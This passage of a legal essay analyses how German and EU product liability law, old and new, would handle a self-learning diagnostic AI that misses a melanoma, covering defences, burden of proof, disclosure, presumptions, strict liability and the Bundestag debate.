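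Continued learning can legally turn a program into a new product. According to the German government's explanatory notes, the rules on substantial modifications also apply to changes an AI system makes through learning. Product safety law determines which changes are substantial. If it provides no standard, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new danger, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Learning to rate moles slightly differently would probably not be a substantial change, but starting to recommend treatments might be.

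This has three consequences:

- The period after which claims expire, normally ten years, starts again when somebody supplies the modified product or puts it into service.
- A patient could argue that a program first supplied before 9 December 2026 falls under the new Act if it changed substantially afterwards.
- A hospital that retrains the program substantially without the manufacturer's agreement and then uses it may become liable as the manufacturer of the modified version.

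In *Drucksache 775/25*, the Bundesrat, the chamber representing Germany's federal states, proposed clarifying that installation, repair and maintenance do not normally amount to a substantial modification. It also asked for the exceptions in section 9(2) to be reworded, but full harmonisation left the Bundestag little room to change the substance of these exceptions.

### What remains of the development-risk defence

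The exceptions for software and missing updates restrict only the later-defect defence. A manufacturer of medical AI can still invoke the development-risk defence under Article 11(1)(e), which section 9(1) no. 3 of the bill implements. But if it retains control over the product, it has to take account of knowledge that emerged after the sale. The German government concludes that such a manufacturer has to follow scientific progress and, where necessary, correct defects that have become discoverable.

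In the skin-image case, the result depends on when the hazard could first have been discovered. The table applies if the program was defective and the manufacturer could supply updates throughout.

| When the hazard became discoverable | Development-risk defence under the old Act | Development-risk defence under the new Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before the manufacturer first supplied the program | Fails | Fails |
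| After the first supply but before the patient's appointment | Succeeds | Fails |
| After the appointment but before the melanoma spread | Succeeds | Uncertain |
| After the melanoma had spread | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The third case is uncertain because a missed cancer does not injure the patient at a single moment. The manufacturer will argue that the relevant moment is the day of the wrong rating, when nobody could have discovered the hazard. The patient will answer that the real injury was the spread of the cancer over the following months, and that a timely correction would have led the hospital to examine her again. The patient's view fits the purpose of the rule better because the manufacturer could still have prevented the harm.

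Article 18 of the EU directive also allows member states to keep existing rules that hold manufacturers liable for development risks, and to introduce new ones for specific categories of products if they are proportionate and justified by the public interest. Germany could thus have tried to exclude the defence for medical AI. The Bundesregierung's bill excludes it only for certain authorised products containing genetically modified organisms, where German law already did so. The government's reason was that genetic engineering may cause harm nobody could foresee during development, and that victims should still receive compensation. This reasoning could largely apply to self-learning medical software too, although manufacturers can usually update software after its release, which they cannot do with a genetically modified organism.

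German law already treats medicines differently. Under the Medicinal Products Act, a pharmaceutical company may have to compensate patients for a drug's harmful effects even if nobody could have discovered them when the drug came onto the market. A patient injured by an equally undiscoverable flaw in a diagnostic program may get no compensation.

The dispute over autonomous behaviour continues under the new Act. Recital 32, on products designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour, supports Teubner and Zech, because a manufacturer can hardly be responsible for such behaviour and also be excused because it was unexpected. But Article 11(1)(e) contains no exception for AI. The most plausible way to reconcile the recital with the article is to ask, as in the airbag case, whether the general hazard was discoverable.

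Once a manufacturer can no longer supply updates, the new Act does not hold it responsible for defects that arise later. But section 823(1) BGB continues to apply, and a manufacturer that learns of a danger may still have to warn the hospitals that use its program.

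## What the patient must prove, and whether liability should be strict

In the skin-image case, the manufacturer knows how it trained the program, which tests the program passed and how many melanomas it has missed elsewhere, but the patient doesn't. If a disputed fact remains unclear, the party that had to prove it loses on that point, so the burden of proof can decide the case.

### The burden under the old Act

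Section 1(4) of the old Act requires the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The manufacturer has to prove only the facts behind its defences, such as the development-risk defence. The standard of proof is also high. A German judge must be convinced to the point of having no reasonable doubt, so showing that a defect is slightly more likely than not does not help the patient much.

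The patient can easily prove the damage from her medical records, but causation is harder to prove. She has to show that the defect led to the wrong rating, that the dermatologist would have removed the mole if the program had rated it as suspicious, and that removal at that time would have stopped the cancer from spreading. Doctors can give evidence on the removal and the spread, but they cannot explain why the program rated the mole as harmless.

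Katzenmeier notes that faults in AI systems take much more effort to find than faults in conventional goods, which are visible or at least open to an expert's examination. The fault may lie in the control algorithm, the design of the neural network or an incomplete set of training data. A single wrong rating proves little, because even a good program misses some melanomas. An expert would need the training data and a large collection of test images, and the manufacturer may have both. Because of interconnection risk, the expert may also have to examine the hospital's record system.

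### The fowl-pest judgment

Under section 823(1) BGB, the patient is better off on the question of fault, because the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. The Federal Court of Justice placed this burden on the manufacturer in a 1968 case about a poultry farm (BGHZ 51, 91). A vet had vaccinated the hens against fowl pest, and thousands of them died of the disease within days because the vaccine contained active virus. The court reasoned that the farmer could not know what had gone wrong at the vaccine plant.

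But the farmer had already proved that the vaccine was contaminated and that it had killed the hens. The judgment reversed the burden of proof only for fault, and a patient injured by medical AI will often be unable to prove the defect or the causal link. Even if she proves both, the manufacturer may still rebut the presumption of fault by showing that the error was unforeseeable and unavoidable.

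The court later went further in a case about an exploding lemonade bottle (BGHZ 104, 323). A bottler that had neglected its duty to inspect reusable bottles and preserve the results had to prove that the bottle was sound when it left the plant. A court could similarly shift the burden of proof to a software company that keeps no records of its versions and tests. That would help the patient against a careless manufacturer, but not against one with complete records that she cannot see.

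### Is there a "liability gap"?

Katzenmeier considers the term "liability gap" misleading because it suggests that every injury must give rise to a claim. German law starts from the opposite principle, *casum sentit dominus*, under which a loss stays with the person who suffers it unless there is a reason to shift it to someone else. He recognises two such reasons: the other person caused the harm unlawfully and culpably, or is responsible for a special danger. In his view, the purpose of liability law is to define these conditions, not to compensate every victim.

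Teubner calls this principle "merciless". Katzenmeier cites his criticism that it is fundamentally unjust to treat new digital risks as part of the general risks of life. Teubner also objects that companies would gain an advantage by replacing employees with machines.

Katzenmeier is right that an uncompensated injury does not by itself prove that the law is deficient. Patients also go without compensation when a careful dermatologist misses a melanoma. But this does not settle whether autonomous software is a special danger for which somebody should be responsible. It also does not justify leaving a patient without compensation when the program was defective and she could not prove it, because the law already recognises a reason to shift the loss and only the evidence is missing.

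### Katzenmeier's proposal

Katzenmeier's own reform is aimed at this problem of evidence. He would combine three rules:

- The manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not at fault.
- The manufacturer has to prove that the product was not defective.
- The patient still has to establish causation, but courts make this easier for her.

Katzenmeier justifies the rule on causation by pointing to interconnection risk. A patient has no influence on how a hospital links its systems, so he is not convinced that she should lose her case because nobody can reconstruct what happened between those systems.

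Only the EU can reverse the burden of proving a defect under the Product Liability Act, but Katzenmeier urged German courts to reverse it for digital products under section 823(1) BGB if legislators did nothing. An EU expert group recommended a reversal in 2019, the German government expressed doubts about the idea in 2020, and the 73rd German Jurists' Conference supported it in 2022.

Katzenmeier and Voigt argued in a 2021 essay that courts could already borrow a rule on causation from the Medicinal Products Act. Under section 84(2), the court presumes that a drug caused the harm if it was capable of doing so in the circumstances of the case. The court considers the dose, the timing, the symptoms and the patient's state of health, among other things. The presumption does not apply if something else could also have caused the harm, but another drug does not normally count.

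This exception for other drugs suits interconnected software. By analogy, the manufacturer of the skin-image program could not defeat the presumption simply by blaming the record system. It could still argue that the tumour was so aggressive that it would have spread anyway.

EU law limits how far courts can apply the idea under the old Act. In Sanofi Pasteur (C-621/15, 2017), a case about a vaccine and multiple sclerosis, the EU Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, but prohibited rules under which certain facts automatically prove causation. A court that weighs all the circumstances, as section 84(2) requires, has a good chance of staying within these limits.

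### Strict liability for risk

Under strict liability for risk (*Gefährdungshaftung*), the manufacturer would have to pay if a special danger of its product caused harm, even if the product was not defective. German law holds car keepers liable in this way. Most German authors think the old Product Liability Act already imposes such liability. Katzenmeier disagrees. Because the Act makes a manufacturer liable only for supplying a defective product, he calls it liability for objectively wrongful conduct.

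Wagner and Zech support strict liability for autonomous systems, as did the Jurists' Conference. Katzenmeier concedes their main practical argument, that the difficulties of proving a defect would disappear if no defect were required. Manufacturers would also bear the full cost of the harm, and no court would have to decide how many missed melanomas are acceptable. Wagner considers a reversed burden of proof the second-best solution.

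Katzenmeier objects that Germany could not introduce such a liability alone, because of full harmonisation. He is right, but his own reversal under the Product Liability Act faces the same obstacle. The obstacle is a reason to address the proposal to the EU legislature rather than reject it.

He also warns that strict liability could seriously hinder innovation, since manufacturers would be liable even for lawful conduct. For medical AI, this objection is stronger than it first appears, because the safer method can carry the higher liability costs. In the invented figures used earlier, careful dermatologists miss 150 of 1,000 common melanomas and the program misses 100. Under strict liability, the manufacturer would pay for all 100, while the dermatologists would pay for none of theirs because they were not careless. Some hospitals might avoid the program because of these costs, though the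 effect would be smaller if they were only a small part of its price.

Finally, Katzenmeier doubts that strict liability fits autonomy risk. He relies on Teubner's distinction between the danger of a malfunctioning object and the danger of a wrong decision. A car is dangerous because it is heavy and fast, whereas a diagnostic program injures nobody physically, and a melanoma it misses would have been there anyway. If every missed melanoma counted as the program's special danger, the manufacturer would in effect guarantee correct diagnoses, which German law does not require doctors to do.

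However, Teubner's distinction does not lead to Katzenmeier's solution either. Teubner concludes that whoever uses the algorithm should be liable for its wrong decisions as they would be for an assistant's, which gives no reason to require that the product be defective. The better argument for Katzenmeier's model is that it helps patients who cannot prove a defect but does not make manufacturers pay for the errors that even a good program makes.

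As for users, Germany could probably abolish the hospital's defence in section 831 BGB on its own, as Katzenmeier wants. In Dutrueux (C-495/10, 2011), the EU Court of Justice let France hold a hospital liable without fault for a defective heated mattress, provided the patient could still sue the manufacturer. Katzenmeier also discusses replacing individual liability with collective insurance, modelled on statutory accident insurance, or adding a compensation fund. Patients would then not have to prove who caused the harm. But he thinks it is difficult to define which injuries such a scheme should cover, expects it to weaken the incentive to prevent harm, and notes that nobody has settled who would pay.

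### Disclosure and presumptions in the new law

Under Article 10(1) of the 2024 Directive, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. The Directive gives her access to the manufacturer's evidence and requires the court to presume a defect or causation in certain situations, but it does not reverse the burden of proof. Katzenmeier noted that the Commission had already preferred this approach to a reversal in its 2022 proposal.

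Article 9, which section 19 of the German government's bill implements, allows a claimant who makes her claim plausible to ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The patient could present the photograph, the rating, the later diagnosis and a dermatologist's opinion that the mole already looked suspicious. She could then request the program's test results, its error rates after each round of learning and reports of other missed melanomas. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer can also request evidence from her, such as older photographs of the mole.

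Article 9 gives the patient a right to disclosure only against a defendant. If she sues only the manufacturer of the skin-image program, she cannot use Article 9 to obtain the record system's files from the other company. She may therefore have to sue both companies before she knows which one is responsible.

Article 10 then provides for several presumptions, which section 20 of the bill adopts:

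| The court presumes | if |
|---|---|
| A defect | the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence despite its duty to do so |
| A defect | the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | an obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the harm |
| Causation | the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
| A defect, causation or both | proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she cannot prove is likely |

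The rule on obvious malfunctions will rarely help the patient. Recital 46 gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. A program that rates every photograph as harmless has obviously malfunctioned, but one that misses a single melanoma may be working as well as anyone can expect.

The presumption of causation is more useful. Suppose the disclosed records show that the program missed 80 of 1,000 common melanomas on delivery and 140 after some months of learning, and the court considers this decline a defect. At least 60 of the 140 misses, or about 43%, are new. On these figures alone, the patient could not prove that the decline led to her wrong rating. Under the new Act, the court would presume causation, because a melanoma discovered too late is typical harm from a program that has become worse at recognising them. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption by showing that the version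 it delivered also rates her mole as harmless.

If the records remain inconclusive, the patient can rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases. Recital 48 mentions innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of complexity, and the patient does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. But she still has to show that a defect or causation is likely, and the Directive does not specify how likely it must be.

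The following table compares the new rules with Katzenmeier's proposal and strict liability. It assumes that causation is clear and no defence applies.

| What the court finds about the program | Old Act | New Act | Katzenmeier's proposal | Strict liability for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was defective | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| It may have been defective | Not liable | Liable if a presumption applies | Liable | Liable |
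| It was safe enough but missed this melanoma | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

The new Act thus differs from Katzenmeier's proposal mainly where a defect is possible but not likely. For machine learning, this difference may be small in practice if courts require little evidence that a defect is likely.

### Which safety rules count

The most important safety rules for medical AI are in the Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers, among other things, to manage risks, validate their software, make sure it performs reliably and monitor it after the sale. A manufacturer that never validated its program for a common type of melanoma could face a presumption of defect. A late entry in a device register would not trigger that presumption, because the duty to register does not protect patients from missed cancers.

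The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including suitable training data, accuracy, human oversight and automatic logging of the system's operation. For AI in medical devices, these duties are due to apply only from August 2028. A Commission proposal of December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would largely exempt medical devices from direct application of these duties and leave it to the Commission to add such requirements to medical device law. If the European Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal in this form, the presumption would depend on those later rules instead.

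It is also unclear what a breach of a safety rule proves. Under Article 7, a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective, and the manufacturer cannot rebut this, but under Article 10 the same breach only creates a presumption of defectiveness. Wagner pointed out in his written statement that both cannot be true, and he advised the Bundestag to leave the contradiction to the EU Court of Justice.

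### The dispute in the Bundestag

Business representatives mainly attacked the rules on evidence. The German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK) had argued in its *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that these rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure. At the legal affairs committee's hearing on 13 April, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung* (2026), the chamber's representative Julian Kulaga warned that a competitor could secretly finance a lawsuit to obtain a start-up's algorithms and source code. The bill, which refers to the Trade Secrets Act, lets a court fine claimants who misuse trade secrets up to €100,000 or detain them for up to six months. Kulaga replied that the deterrent effect depends on the secret's value.

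Rupert Bellinghausen, who represented the German Bar Association and defends companies in product liability cases, accepted that claimants need help with AI because they cannot look inside it. He was more worried about the presumption for complex cases. If courts were satisfied with a low likelihood, he argued, manufacturers would be liable because a product was complex or merely suspected of being defective, and insurance premiums and prices would rise. The insurers' association GDV expects lawsuits to become more frequent, longer and more expensive, partly because the new law contains many undefined terms.

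Wagner thought warnings of a litigation industry were exaggerated, because claimants must first make their case plausible and can obtain only necessary and proportionate evidence. He added that they mainly want to see customer complaints and recorded injuries, which are not protected as trade secrets. That may be true for a simple product such as a kettle, but the patient in the skin-image case may also need to know which images the manufacturer used for training and how it tested the program. A company has better reasons to keep this information secret.

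Wagner and Kulaga wanted a procedure in which only the court and neutral experts see the secret material. This would restrict the patient's right to examine the evidence against her, but Wagner argued that it would help her enforce her claim. A court-appointed expert could test the program and report its error rates without revealing the code. For medical AI, this seems better than refusing disclosure, provided the patient can question the expert's methods.

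The experts also disagreed about how much the presumptions would change. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna who had worked on EU product liability reform, thought the presumption of causation was probably not fundamentally different from the prima facie evidence German courts already accept. But a defendant normally has to prove the opposite to rebut a statutory presumption, whereas it can defeat prima facie evidence by showing a serious possibility that events took an unusual course. Martin Schmidt-Kessel of the University of Bayreuth wanted the Act to state expressly that the presumptions are rebuttable. He also noted that when a manufacturer withholds evidence, the law presumes a defect but does not automatically presume causation.

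### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

None of these rules automatically applies to a claim under section 823(1) BGB. In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims under national law. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The directive would have covered claims against users as well as manufacturers but, as Katzenmeier observed, would not have created a new ground of liability.

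The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Wagner welcomed this, although he finds it absurd that a patient can demand evidence under the new Product Liability Act but apparently not when she bases the same claim on section 823(1). He would rather give all parties to civil lawsuits a general right to evidence.

For a program first supplied in June 2026, the patient therefore cannot rely on Article 9 or the presumptions in Article 10. A court can order the manufacturer to produce documents under sections 142 and 144 of the Code of Civil Procedure, but it does not have to. Katzenmeier's call for the courts to reverse the burden of proof under section 823(1) matters most for such older programs. A manufacturer will reply that the EU has since considered and rejected a general reversal, but that decision concerned the Directive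 and does not bind German courts when they apply section 823(1).
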